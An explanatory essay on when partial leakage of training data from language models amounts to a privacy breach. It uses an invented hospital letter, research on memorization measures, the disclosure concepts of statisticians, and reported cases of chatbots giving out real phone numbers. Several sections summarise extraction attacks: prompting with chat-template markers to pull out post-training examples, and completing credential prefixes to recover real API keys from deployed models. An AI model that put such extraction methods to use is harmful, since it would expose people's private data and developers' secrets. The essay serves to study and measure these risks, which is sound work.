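# When partial leakage of training data becomes a privacy breach

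## What is partial leakage, and what could make it a breach?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, but developers also train models on e-mails, medical notes and other private material. A model can later reproduce some of this text. When the output contains a person's full name, address and telephone number exactly as they appeared in the training data, few people would doubt that the person's privacy is at stake. Partial leakage is a less obvious case, in which the output reveals something about the training data without reproducing a person's identifying details in full and word for word. It may reveal only the layout of a form, or it may reveal a fact that a person has kept from an employer for years.

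### How a model comes to repeat its training text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in the training documents. To generate text, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

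*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that, with this way of scoring, the best possible score goes to a model that has memorized what comes next after every passage in its training set. The score does not distinguish between memorizing the spelling of a common word and memorizing a patient's telephone number.

Models do not have room to memorize everything. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, mention a model of about 32 gigabytes trained on about 7 terabytes of text. Memorization is also uneven, and Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in their survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, list repetition in the training data and model size among the main influences on it. Unusual passages are also at risk, according to Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) in *What Does it Mean for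 a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, and these are more likely to be private. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) treats overfitting, where a model does much better on its training text than on new text, as a sufficient but not necessary condition for memorization. Many people once assumed that only overfitted models would leak.

Memorization means that an output depends on a particular training record and would differ if the developers had left that record out. Generalization means that the output follows from patterns across many records and would be much the same without any one of them. A reader cannot tell from the output alone which of the two produced it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly states 2 to the power of 100. The answer may have been in its training data, or the model may have learned to multiply.

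Their answer is to measure memorization in bits, by comparing the model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge. In simplified form, the amount memorized about a text x is

log₂ [ max(p_model(x), p_reference(x)) / p_reference(x) ]

where p is the probability that each model gives to x. Take an eight-digit patient number. A reference model that has never met the number can only guess, so it gives the right digits a probability of one in 100 million. If the trained model gives them a probability of one half, it holds about 25.6 bits about that one record. For a stock phrase such as "Thank you for referring this patient", the two probabilities are close and the result is near zero, however exactly the model reproduces the phrase. The choice of reference matters a good deal. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model whose training data included the smaller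 model's, and a record that both had memorized would then pass for general knowledge.

### One letter, five partial leaks

Suppose a model's training data includes a hospital's letters. In one of them (the letter and everyone in it are invented), a neurologist writes to a family doctor about Ruth Calder, who was born on 3 May 1968 and lives in a village near the hospital. The letter gives her patient number, KD-5520-7314, and states that she has epilepsy. It opens and closes with the hospital's standard wording. The model never prints the whole letter, but it could reveal any of the following.

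| Kind of partial leakage | What an outsider gets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Format leak | Patient numbers at this hospital have two letters and eight digits | Any actual patient's number |
| Template leak | The standard opening and closing paragraphs | Everything that belonged to Ruth Calder |
| Near-verbatim extraction | KD-5520-7814 | One correct digit |
| Attribute leak | Ruth Calder has epilepsy | The rest of the letter |
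| Membership inference | The letter was in the training data | Any text from the letter, unless the outsider already had it |

Membership inference differs from the other rows because the model need not print anything from the letter. The outsider already has a copy, or some of its details, and looks for signs that the model was trained on it, such as an unusually high probability for its exact wording. A related technique, attribute inference, uses the model and known facts about a person to work out an unknown one. For example, someone who knows Ruth Calder's age and village might try to infer her diagnosis.

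Calling an output "near-verbatim" requires a threshold. One common approach, which Xiong and colleagues describe, counts the edits needed to turn the output into the original, divides by the length, and accepts anything below a chosen limit. This score treats all characters alike, so a wrong digit in a patient number counts as much as a wrong letter in "sincerely".

### What statisticians mean by disclosure

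Statistical agencies faced a version of this problem long before language models. They publish tables based on people's confidential answers, and the field of statistical disclosure control studies what those tables reveal. Its standard vocabulary comes from a 1993 report by Duncan and others, quoted in *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22*, the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's guide for US agencies. Identity disclosure happens when an outsider works out whom a released record belongs to. Attribute disclosure happens when the release reveals sensitive information about a person. Inferential disclosure happens when the release lets an outsider estimate something about a person more accurately than they could without it.

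If the model printed the letter with the birth date and village but without the name and number, a neighbour might still recognise Ruth Calder. That would be identity disclosure. The birth date and village would be quasi-identifiers, which are facts that do not identify a person alone but can do so in combination. *Understanding PII Leakage in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Li and colleagues) counts a name as a quasi-identifier, while *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues) counts it as a direct identifier. Both choices are reasonable, since a name that only one person in a village has may be shared by hundreds across the country.

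The neighbour also needed auxiliary information, meaning whatever an attacker knows before querying the model. Lukas and colleagues classify attacks by how much of this information the attacker has. An attacker who knows nothing about the training data can only try to extract names and numbers. One who knows the surrounding text can ask the model to fill a gap in it. If the attacker also has a short list of candidates, they need only ask which one fits best. A model's owner rarely knows which of these attackers to expect.

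Identity and attribute disclosure can occur separately, as Domingo-Ferrer (2025) explains in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*. Suppose a neighbour knows that Ruth Calder wrote one of three anonymous letters, and in all three the writer mentions having epilepsy. The neighbour learns her diagnosis without finding out which letter is hers.

Inferential disclosure has caused more trouble. *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods*, the working paper's chapter of definitions, gives the example of a table showing that income closely follows the price of a person's home. House prices are often public, so a reader can use the table to estimate a neighbour's income. Some agencies disregard this kind of disclosure, arguing that statistics exist to support inference and that such estimates are often poor guides to any one individual. *From Statistical Disclosure Control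 to Fair AI* (2026) recounts a much stricter goal that the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977. Under it, nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a database that they could not have learned without it. A useful publication cannot meet that goal. The house-price table, for example, helps readers estimate the income of every homeowner, including those who never answered the survey.

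In its 2023 guidance on removing identities from government data, NIST, the US standards institute, called the traditional definition ambiguous. It proposed that a confidentiality breach occurs when an inference about someone improves because the publisher used that person's own data. Inferences that an outsider could have made from everyone else's data do not count. The baseline is therefore how well the attacker would do without the model, or with a model trained without the record in question. The same test separates memorization from generalization, which connects the statisticians' terms to those used in machine learning. If a model links epilepsy to a drug that Ruth Calder takes, and would do so without her letter, then it has not breached her confidentiality under NIST's definition. The definition does not specify how large an improvement should cause concern.

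Machine-learning researchers have added membership disclosure to the list. It can be serious, though it looks weak beside the others. Domingo-Ferrer notes that if everyone in the training data has a certain disease, proof of membership reveals the disease. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that identity and membership disclosure matter to privacy only where they lead to attribute disclosure. That seems right only if "attribute" is read broadly enough to include facts such as the town where the hospital is, which for a person in hiding is as confidential as any diagnosis.

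### Three senses of "breach"

People use "breach" to mean at least three different things, and much disagreement about partial leakage comes from confusing them.

In the technical sense, a breach is a tester's finding that a model outputs something it got from a particular training record. In the sense of harm, a breach is something that happens to a person, as when Ruth Calder's employer hears about her epilepsy and takes her off a job that involves driving. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) bases its account of privacy on protection against harms from the use of personal data. In the legal sense, a breach is an event that gives somebody duties or liabilities. Whether a partial output can be a breach in this sense depends first on whether the law counts the output as personal data.

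Any of these can occur without the others. If a model reproduces the hospital's standard closing paragraph, a tester may have a valid technical finding, but no patient is worse off. A model that was not trained on the letter might still guess from Ruth Calder's medication that she has epilepsy, and her employer might act on the guess. She would then suffer the same harm as from a leak, even if the guess were wrong.

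Brown and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't be called privacy-preserving just because current attacks fail to extract information from it, since attacks improve over time. They also object to a standard that protects people only from harmful disclosures. In their view, a model may reveal private information only in the right contexts and to the right people, and a disclosure can break that rule before it harms anyone.

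### Consent or context

One view is that a disclosure is wrong in itself, apart from its consequences, when the person concerned has not consented to it. Cheng and colleagues define the leakage of PII (personally identifiable information, such as names and identity numbers) as the disclosure of someone's sensitive personal information without their consent. On a stricter version of this view, any extraction of training data without consent violates privacy, whatever the data are.

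This standard has several advantages. A tester can apply it without first working out the norms of every profession whose documents went into the model. Nobody has to predict which fragment will later do damage, which is hard when attackers can combine an output with facts the tester has never seen. It also leaves the decision to the person concerned rather than to a company that would like to keep using the data.

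It is hard to say whose consent counts. The neurologist wrote the letter, the hospital keeps it, and it is about Ruth Calder. If it mentions her sister's seizures, it is about her sister too. Lukas and colleagues distinguish between who contributed a record and whom it describes, and protecting the contributors can leave the people described exposed. Brown and colleagues doubt that individuals can give informed consent to training, because researchers are still measuring the risks and one person's secrets appear in other people's messages. The strict version also covers outputs that concern nobody, such as a stock phrase that appears in thousands of documents.

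The main alternative is contextual integrity, which the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum (2004) introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, calls it a dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. The theory holds that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information, where "appropriate" means in line with the norms of the social setting. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) says that the theory does not treat data leakage in itself as a privacy harm.

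Judging a flow under the theory requires knowing five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes (the "transmission principle"). When a specialist sends the letter to the family doctor, the subject is the patient, the information is a diagnosis, and it passes in confidence for treatment. When a chatbot tells a stranger the same diagnosis, the subject and type of information are the same, but the sender, recipient and terms are different. Consent is one of many possible transmission principles, so its presence or absence does not by itself determine whether a flow is appropriate.

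Under contextual integrity, releasing information can therefore be a violation even if the information was never secret. Carlini and colleagues discuss a model that reproduced a person's contact details. The details were already online as the contact information for a software project, but the model showed them to people who had nothing to do with that project. This counts as a violation under contextual integrity, though not under a test of secrecy.

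Nissenbaum presumes that a departure from established norms is wrong, then tests that presumption by weighing the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting itself. In health care, those purposes matter a great deal, because patients who fear that a diagnosis will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which makes medicine work less well for everyone. The same purposes can also favor sharing information against a patient's wishes, for instance when public health officials need to trace an infection.

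Critics have found two serious problems with the theory. First, the norms are hard to identify. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) observes that neither laws nor user surveys reliably capture them, and *Position* (2025), a paper on how language-model research applies the theory, criticizes researchers for relying on substitutes such as lists of private data types. Second, as *What's Privacy Good for?* argues, a theory built on existing norms gives no grounds for criticizing a bad practice once everybody is used to it. Nissenbaum's weighing of interests and values addresses this in principle, but two careful people can weigh them differently and disagree about the same output, which makes it hard to grade large numbers of leaks consistently.

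The two views will usually agree about Ruth Calder's diagnosis, but they can disagree about the hospital's template. Under the strict consent view, extracting the template is a violation if nobody agreed to it, while Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity doesn't apply unless the wording tells the reader something about a person. The views can also disagree about the diagnosis if Calder once signed a form allowing the hospital to use her letters "for research and development". A defender of consent may then have to accept that a stranger can read her diagnosis in a chat window, but it can still be a violation under contextual integrity.

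## When does a leaked format or template say something about a person?

Most leaked formats and templates reveal nothing about a particular person. Suppose a chatbot prints the paragraph that closes every letter from Ruth Calder's hospital, with the switchboard number and a request to bring a list of medicines to the next appointment. A stranger would learn a little about the hospital and nothing about Calder. Thousands of other patients received the same paragraph, so the model would have learned it even if the neurologist had never written to her doctor. The format of the patient numbers, two letters and eight digits, also reveals nothing about her. The exceptions are templates that very few people share, templates that still contain somebody's real details, and formats that narrow the possible values enough for an attacker to try them.

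### Training with and without one document

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, found a way to measure whether a model would have learned something anyway. They define the counterfactual memorization of a document x as

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three collections (news, general web pages and Wikipedia), giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. Roughly 100 models were trained on any given document and 300 were not, so the same 400 models could score every document in the collection. Comparing just two models would not work because training involves a lot of chance,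 and training a new pair for every document would take too much compute.

Two pages from a stock-options website, which differed in little more than the company, dates and prices, scored about 0.036. A news report about one Texas student's suspension scored 0.28, and an old press announcement in capital letters scored 0.65. Among the roughly 38,000 news documents that had near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to score lower (correlation −0.39). Earlier studies of extraction found the opposite relationship, because repetition makes a passage easier to extract. A hospital's boilerplate is therefore among the text a model is most likely to print, even though it is also among the least likely to depend on any one patient's letter.

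A document with a low overall score can still leak private details. The score is an average over tokens, and a 500-token letter might contain an eight-token patient number. If a model could produce the number only because it had trained on the letter, the number would add just 0.016 to the letter's score, less than half of what the stock-options pages scored. A detail repeated across documents can also score low. Suppose the sentence about Calder's epilepsy appears in five of her letters. If each model trains on a random quarter of the documents, about 68% of the models not trained on a given letter would have trained on at least one of the other four, and the sentence would look like common knowledge. The test for her should compare the model with one trained on none of her records.

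Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, deal with both problems, and they need only two models. They split a set of records in half so that each record's sensitive details are in one half only, train one model on each half, and compare the two models token by token:

advantage = log p_target(token) − log p_reference(token)

Both models learn the wording that the halves share, so it cancels out, while a value that appears in only one half does not. Morris and colleagues' measure in bits also relied on a reference model, but that model could have been trained on the record in question, which is impossible here. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) also starts from Zhang and colleagues' definition and looks for a more efficient way to draw the same distinction.

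An experiment in *TRAP* shows when a model stores a value and when it only learns the pattern behind it. The researchers invented files on job applicants and calculated a portal number for each one from details in the file, using a rule that the text never stated. When the rule was easy, the model learned it and memorized almost nothing. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model could improve only by storing each number with the applicant's name. Stopping training once the model no longer improved on text it hadn't seen, as developers often do, removed much of the memorization. It helped least with rare, unpredictable values in otherwise ordinary text, like a patient number in a standard letter.

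### Templates that few people share

Suppose the hospital has a standard paragraph telling patients who drive school buses to stop work after a seizure, and has used it twice. The paragraph contains no names, but in a district with three school bus drivers, a parent who reads it in a chat window would have very few people to suspect. A similar paragraph for everyone with a driving licence would not identify anyone in particular.

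No particular number of users makes a template safe, because the risk also depends on what the wording reveals and what readers already know. What a tester counts as a template matters too. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024), which studies repetitive phrasing, defines a template as a sequence of four to eight parts of speech, such as "adjective, noun, preposition, noun", that recurs at least a set number of times. In a collection of film reviews, the 100 most common templates included some that appeared only four times.

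A string of grammatical labels can't contain anyone's name, so leaking one is among the least harmful kinds of leak. But the definition counts repetitions, and four could all come from one reviewer with a favourite turn of phrase. A tester who applied the same rule to the words of the hospital's letters could make a worse mistake, treating a sentence as boilerplate because it appears in 40 letters when all 40 are about the same patient. It is safer to count people than repetitions. Zhang and colleagues' score can help find the risky cases because it mainly separates documents that have few near-duplicates. A paragraph found in two letters can score high, while one found in 2,000 almost certainly won't.

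### Templates with a real value left in

A model can also reproduce a template with some of the original content still in it. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, described a version of this in image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, using the term "template verbatims" for outputs that reproduce a training image largely intact. These are harder to detect than full copies because a checker has to find the original and mask part of the picture to see the match. Newer systems still produced them, including some whose developers had removed duplicate images from the training data. Such a copy matters to a person if it reproduces their face, but not if it reproduces only a studio backdrop.

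The same thing happens with text. Developers usually finish a chatbot with post-training, which trains the model on selected questions and good answers. At this stage they wrap every message in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show whose turn it is. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave a model only the markers that open a user's turn and let it continue. Since those markers had appeared only in post-training, the model tended to produce text resembling a post-training example. The researchers mainly used OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training data, so they could search that data for the example closest to each output.

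In one output, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question from a training example, along with the working and the correct answer, but changed the four wrong options. String matching, which usually counts edits, gave a similarity of about 0.70, well below the 0.9 that testers commonly require. Barbero and colleagues instead compared embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text means, and got a similarity of 0.986. They estimate that string matching would have missed at least nine-tenths of the data they could extract.

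That estimate is uncertain because two texts can have similar embeddings just by belonging to the same genre. When the researchers left out the marker for the user's turn and gave the model only a general start marker, the closest training example still had an average similarity of 0.857, against 0.892 with the fuller prompt. They counted a match only above 0.95, a threshold they chose by reading examples, but they did not compare the outputs with those of a model that had never trained on the examples, so some of the matches could be generalization. However, they found a training question that a second model repeated word for word. A model they trained on about 930,000 extracted examples also did about as well as the original on most benchmarks, though clearly worse at following instructions.

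This kind of leak mainly harms the developer, who may have spent heavily on the examples. Leaking an arithmetic question doesn't violate anyone's privacy. The attack also requires control of the chat template, which users normally have only with open models.

String matching can miss a template that the model has copied with small changes. Embeddings are good at finding it, but changing a number barely alters them, and in a hospital letter the number may be the only part specific to a patient. Two letters with the same wording but different patient numbers would have almost identical embeddings. A tester who finds a copied template by its meaning still has to check every name, date and number in it separately.

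### How much a format leaves unknown

Even an empty format can help an attacker, because it reduces the number of values to try. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure that puts such reductions on a common scale. A tester plants a "canary" in the training data, which is a random value in a fixed sentence, such as "The random number is 281265017". After training, the tester ranks every value that could have filled the gap by the probability the model gives it. The exposure of the canary is

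exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value)

Exposure is measured in bits, and each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when using the model. There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the model ranks the true number first, the number's exposure is 29.9 bits and the attacker's first guess is correct. A model that has learned nothing about the number is as likely to rank it in the bottom half as in the top half, which typically gives an exposure of about 1. The remaining uncertainty is log₂ of the number of candidates left, whether the attacker narrowed them down with a model or in some other way.

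| What the attacker knows about a nine-digit number | Candidates left | Bits unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Only the format | 1,000,000,000 | 29.9 |
| The last four digits | 100,000 | 16.6 |
| That it is among the model's top 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| The number itself | 1 | 0 |

Carlini and colleagues planted that canary in about five megabytes of financial news and trained a very small model on the result. The model ranked the true number first out of a billion, ahead of several numbers that differed from it by a digit or two. They also tested Smart Compose, a feature that suggests how to finish sentences in e-mails, which Google had trained on the messages of millions of users. The canaries there were random words. Even one inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10 bits, which puts it in the top thousandth of the candidates but still far from extraction. Canaries that occurred about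 once in a billion sequences showed no measurable exposure.

Exposure is a rank, so a high value does not mean that an ordinary user will see the secret. For example, after the words "The random number is", the small model's most likely next digit was 0, although its top-ranked number began with 2. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses exposure to study planted codes, but separately measures whether the model produces them. It also notes that exposure depends on which candidates the tester includes.

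The hospital's patient numbers show why that choice matters. An outsider who knows only that they consist of ten letters or digits has 51.7 bits of uncertainty. Learning that the format is two letters followed by eight digits reduces this to 36.0 bits. That large reduction still leaves 67.6 billion candidates, and no appointment website would let anyone try more than a tiny fraction of them. But if the hospital issues its numbers in order of registration, someone who knows roughly when Calder first attended could have far fewer to try.

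### Predicting Social Security numbers

US Social Security numbers also have nine digits, and for decades the government did not assign them at random. *Predicting Social Security numbers from public data* (Acquisti and Gross, 2009) showed that an outsider could often work out much of a number from a person's date and state of birth. The government created the numbers to track people's earnings, but banks and lenders came to treat knowing the number as proof of identity.

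The first three digits of a US Social Security number depended on where the applicant lived, the next two followed a published order, and the last four ran in sequence. Before 1989, many people applied years after they were born, which weakened the link between their number and their date and place of birth. A program that then spread nationwide combined the application with birth registration, so babies born in the same state within days of each other began to receive nearby numbers.

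Acquisti and Gross found the pattern in the Death Master File, a list of dead people's Social Security numbers that the government publishes partly to prevent fraud. They sorted the entries by state and date of birth. To predict someone's first five digits, they took the most common combination among people born in the same state at around the same time. They estimated the last four by fitting a line to the numbers in that group. They tested the method on more than half a million entries from the same file, leaving out the target's own entry each time.

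| Successful predictions | Born 1973–1988 | Born 1989–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| First five digits, one attempt | 7% | 44% |
| Whole number, up to 10 attempts | about 0.01% | about 0.1% |
| Whole number, up to 100 attempts | 0.08% | 0.9% |
| Whole number, up to 1,000 attempts | 0.8% | 8.5% |

The predictions were most accurate for small states, because their numbers moved slowly through the sequence. The first guess at the first five digits was correct for 90% of the Vermont entries from 1995, compared with 2% of the California entries from 1980. In some states, the uncertainty fell from 30 bits to about 11, which leaves roughly 2,000 candidates. To test the method on living people, the researchers took birth details from the social-media profiles of 621 students and got the first five digits right for 6.3% of them. That is close to the rate expected from the main test for a group born mostly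 in large states before 1989.

These results undermine a common way of hiding the numbers. Legislators had been promoting rules that blacked out the first five digits in public documents and left the last four visible, although the last four are harder to predict. If every combination were equally likely, hiding the first five digits would leave 16.6 bits unknown. But for people born from 1989 to 2003, two guesses at those digits were enough in 61% of cases.

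How much danger this created is less clear. To commit identity theft with a predicted number, a thief also needs the victim's birth details and somewhere to test the guesses. According to Discover's *Researchers Guess Social Security Numbers From Public Data*, a spokesman for the Social Security Administration called the idea that Acquisti had cracked a code "a dramatic exaggeration" and said the agency, for unrelated reasons, planned to start assigning numbers at random the following year. The security writer Schneier (2009), in *Social Security Numbers are Not Random*, saw no new insecurity, since the numbers were not secret and a thief who wanted a million of them would break into a database. That seems right about thieves who want numbers in bulk, but it is less reassuring for someone whose number had never been in a stolen database, because the pattern covered nearly everyone born in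 the country. Acquisti and Gross noted that random assignment would do little for people who already had a number.

This case is a problem for any definition of a breach that depends on whose data the attacker used. The predictions came from dead people's records, to which a living target had contributed nothing. If a language model learned the same pattern, counterfactual memorization for that person would be zero, and NIST's definition would not count it as a breach of confidentiality, even though the person could still lose money. Deleting their record from the training data would not protect them, but it would help if lenders stopped accepting the number as proof of identity.

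### Keys that coding models suggest

API keys are at the other extreme. These long strings let a program use an online service such as maps or payments. Programmers sometimes leave them in code they publish, and coding models learn from that code. The formats are public. A test key for the payment company Stripe, for example, has a fixed opening followed by 24 letters and digits, which leaves about 143 bits unknown. Nobody could find a working key by trying combinations, so knowing the format gives an attacker essentially nothing. For the same reason, a model that produces a real key has almost certainly memorized it.

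Models also invent keys that can look genuine. Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, took 1,200 public code files that contained keys and similar credentials. They cut each file off just after the credential's fixed opening and had five open coding models complete it. Their method blocked any character that the format did not allow, so a correct format was not evidence that a credential was real. Filters then removed completions that were badly formed, repetitive or full of common words, which left about 45% of the 6,000 as plausible. The researchers counted 1,076 credentials as real because each still worked or could be found on the code-sharing site GitHub outside an obvious usage example.

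The largest group of real keys was Stripe test keys, which are less valuable to a thief than keys to live accounts. Completions for the cloud provider Alibaba passed the plausibility filters up to 99.5% of the time, but few were real. Counting well-formed keys can therefore greatly exaggerate the size of a leak.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, found that most of the plausible keys extracted from a model are invented, even when the model has certainly trained on real ones. They planted 500 valid keys from five providers in the training data of three open models, two of them built for coding. The share of plausible extracted keys that matched a planted one ranged from about 2% for OpenAI keys to 24% for Google keys. They also extracted six keys from models already in public use: three from Qwen3-27B, two from Claude Haiku 4.5 and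 one from GPT-Codex 5.3. Each had a public match on GitHub, and strings that long are very unlikely to match by chance. For ethical reasons, Zhao and colleagues did not try the keys on the live services, and the owners may have cancelled some of them long ago.

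## How can you tell a memorized detail from a good guess?

An API key that a model invents is useless to a thief, because almost none of the possible keys are in use. A much larger share of possible phone numbers are in use, so if a chatbot invents one in a valid format, there is a fair chance that it belongs to somebody. That person can then get calls even if the number was never in the training data.

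### Chatbots that gave out phone numbers

In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. According to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), the report covered ongoing work by doctoral student Yael Eiger and two collaborators on how people can use chatbots to find personal information. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), a journalist then described getting their own old address and phone number from ChatGPT. Because these details were once correct, they must have come from some record, but the model could have learned that record in training or found it on an old web page while answering.

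The source is harder to guess in a Spanish case. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes Fernando, a 39-year-old engineer who withheld his surname. In August, a customer of an online pharmacy wrote to him demanding a refund. Fernando had nothing to do with the pharmacy. The customer sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, gave his mobile number as the pharmacy's. By the end of October he had received at least eight calls and messages meant for businesses, including ones about a used mountain bike and an order of mangoes. Most of the mistakes he could trace came from Gemini Flash, but ChatGPT had given his number to a Russian cook looking for restaurant work.

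Nobody has established why the models produced that number. Fernando has had it since 2021 and suspects it once belonged to a company. *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026) gives two explanations. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the assistants are picking up numbers that web pages associate with businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia, suggests a model could generate the number without any business record behind it. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that Google also called it a possible hallucination, meaning a false statement that a model presents as fact, and that an ordinary Google search for the number found nothing.

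Evenly random digits cannot explain the case, because there are 100 million possible Spanish mobile numbers beginning with 6 alone, and a generator that treated them all alike would almost never produce the same one twice. As Hernández-Orallo points out, models favor some digits over others, so a model could keep returning to one number without having memorized it. Still, two companies' products gave out the same number, which makes a shared source, such as an old business listing, somewhat more likely. Google's lack of results does not rule out such a source, since a page can disappear after developers have copied it for training.

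### Four possible origins

A phone number in a chatbot's answer can come from the model's weights (parameters), a live web search, the user's context, or chance. The context is everything the model can read while it answers, including the conversation, attached files and saved notes about the user. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that private details in the context can affect a model's ordinary answers enough for an observer to work out those details, even when the model refuses to state them.

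| Origin | How the number reaches the answer | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model stored the number in training | Retraining without the record, or blocking the number in outputs |
| Live web search | The assistant reads a page while answering | Correcting the page or removing it from search |
| The user's own context | The number is in the conversation, a file or a saved note | Deleting it there |
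| Chance | The model generates digits that happen to be somebody's | Blocking the number in outputs, since there is no record to delete |

Fernando gets the same calls whether the model memorized his number or guessed it. The people who contacted him lost some privacy too. One woman, who thought she was writing to a clinic, asked about a vaginal laser treatment for menopause symptoms, and her message reached a stranger along with her name and photograph. This could happen even if no model had any information about her.

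If the number came from an old listing, the model correctly memorized a fact about a company, and repeating it harmed Fernando, who was never in the training data. A tester looking for breaches in the technical sense would have a valid finding, but about the company's record. If the number arose by chance, the tester would have no finding, and Fernando would be no better off. The origin matters mainly for choosing a remedy and judging how much else the model might leak. The law has its own rules on inaccurate information about people.

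### A correct address that the model never saw

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, separated two ways of getting a contact detail out of a model. In memorization, the model continues a training passage with the detail that followed it. In association, the model supplies the detail when given the owner's name. Lukas and colleagues rank three kinds of attack by how much auxiliary information they use, with extraction using the least, reconstruction more and inference the most. These terms describe what the tester put in and don't establish whether a correct answer came from a training record or was a good guess.

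Suppose Ruth Calder's Gmail address is her first name, a dot and her surname, and it appears nowhere in a model's training data. A tester types "name: Ruth Calder, email:" and the model completes the address correctly, because it has learned from millions of other addresses that people often use their names. Anyone who knew her name could have made the same guess without a model, but a tester who only counts correct answers would record a leak.

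Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, devised a way to separate such cases from more convincing evidence. They measure how much of the answer the prompt already contains:

overlap = (length of the longest unbroken run of characters that the answer shares with the prompt) ÷ (length of the answer)

Before comparing, they convert the text to lower case and remove spaces and punctuation. For an e-mail address, they drop the ending (such as ".com"), score the parts before and after the @ sign separately, and average the two scores, weighting each by its length. For a phone number, they compare only the digits.

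In the example, the part before the @ sign has ten letters, and all ten appear in the prompt in the right order, so it scores 1. The domain, "gmail", has five letters. The label "email" in the prompt contains four of them in a row, so the domain scores 0.8. The overlap for the whole address is

(10 × 1 + 5 × 0.8) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.93

The opening of the neurologist's letter contains nothing that would help a model guess Calder's patient number, KD-5520-7314, so the number would score close to zero after that text. If a model still completed it correctly, that would be very hard to explain without memorization.

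Luo and colleagues then count successes only among the records whose prompts hint at the answer less than a chosen limit, τ:

hit rate(τ) = share of answers that are exactly right, among records with overlap below τ

Lowering the limit τ should sharply reduce a model's hit rate if its successes came from hints in the prompts, but many successes should remain under a strict limit if they came from memorized records.

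### What happened when the hints were gone

Luo and colleagues tested three models trained on mC4, a public collection of web text in many languages, so they could check whether a given record was in the training data. They took nearly 49,000 records in 32 languages, each with a name, an e-mail address and a phone number. In the main test, they gave each model the 100 tokens before the address or number and let it continue with the most probable tokens.

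| Model size (parameters) | E-mail addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 527 (1.08%) | 118 (0.23%) |
| 1.3 billion | 364 (0.75%) | 91 (0.19%) |
| 560 million | 111 (0.23%) | 17 (0.03%) |

These rates are already low, and most of the successes had strong hints. For the largest model, the average overlap was 0.90 for the e-mail addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When Luo and colleagues kept only the records with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rate for e-mail addresses fell close to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by a digit or two. An 11-digit number that matches the fax number before it in all but the last digit has an overlap of 10/11, or 0.91. Half of the largest model's phone successes were in French, where such near-duplicates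 were common.

Among the few successes that remained, the 13-billion-parameter model recovered one Belarusian e-mail address with an overlap of zero and one English phone number with an overlap of 0.20. Such cases hardly affect an average over 49,000 records, but an investigator looking for real memorization should start with them, and the average would not matter to the people whose details were recovered.

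The models succeeded even less often when given a name instead of the original text. The largest model produced the right e-mail address in about 0.06% of attempts, and roughly 80% of the three models' correct addresses were at Gmail. English prompts raised the largest model's rate to 0.11%, mostly through more Gmail addresses, and Luo and colleagues suspect that the "mail" in the prompt made the model more likely to write "gmail". The few phone successes were all in Russian, and in each case the prompt included the person's e-mail address, which contained the digits of the phone number.

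The most persuasive evidence comes from 16,826 records whose e-mail addresses were not in the training data. At each level of overlap, the models succeeded about as often with these records as with those they had trained on. The probability a model gave to the correct answer also rose with overlap in almost the same way for both groups. A tester who treats a high probability as a sign of memorization could therefore wrongly conclude that a model had memorized an e-mail address that was not in its training data.

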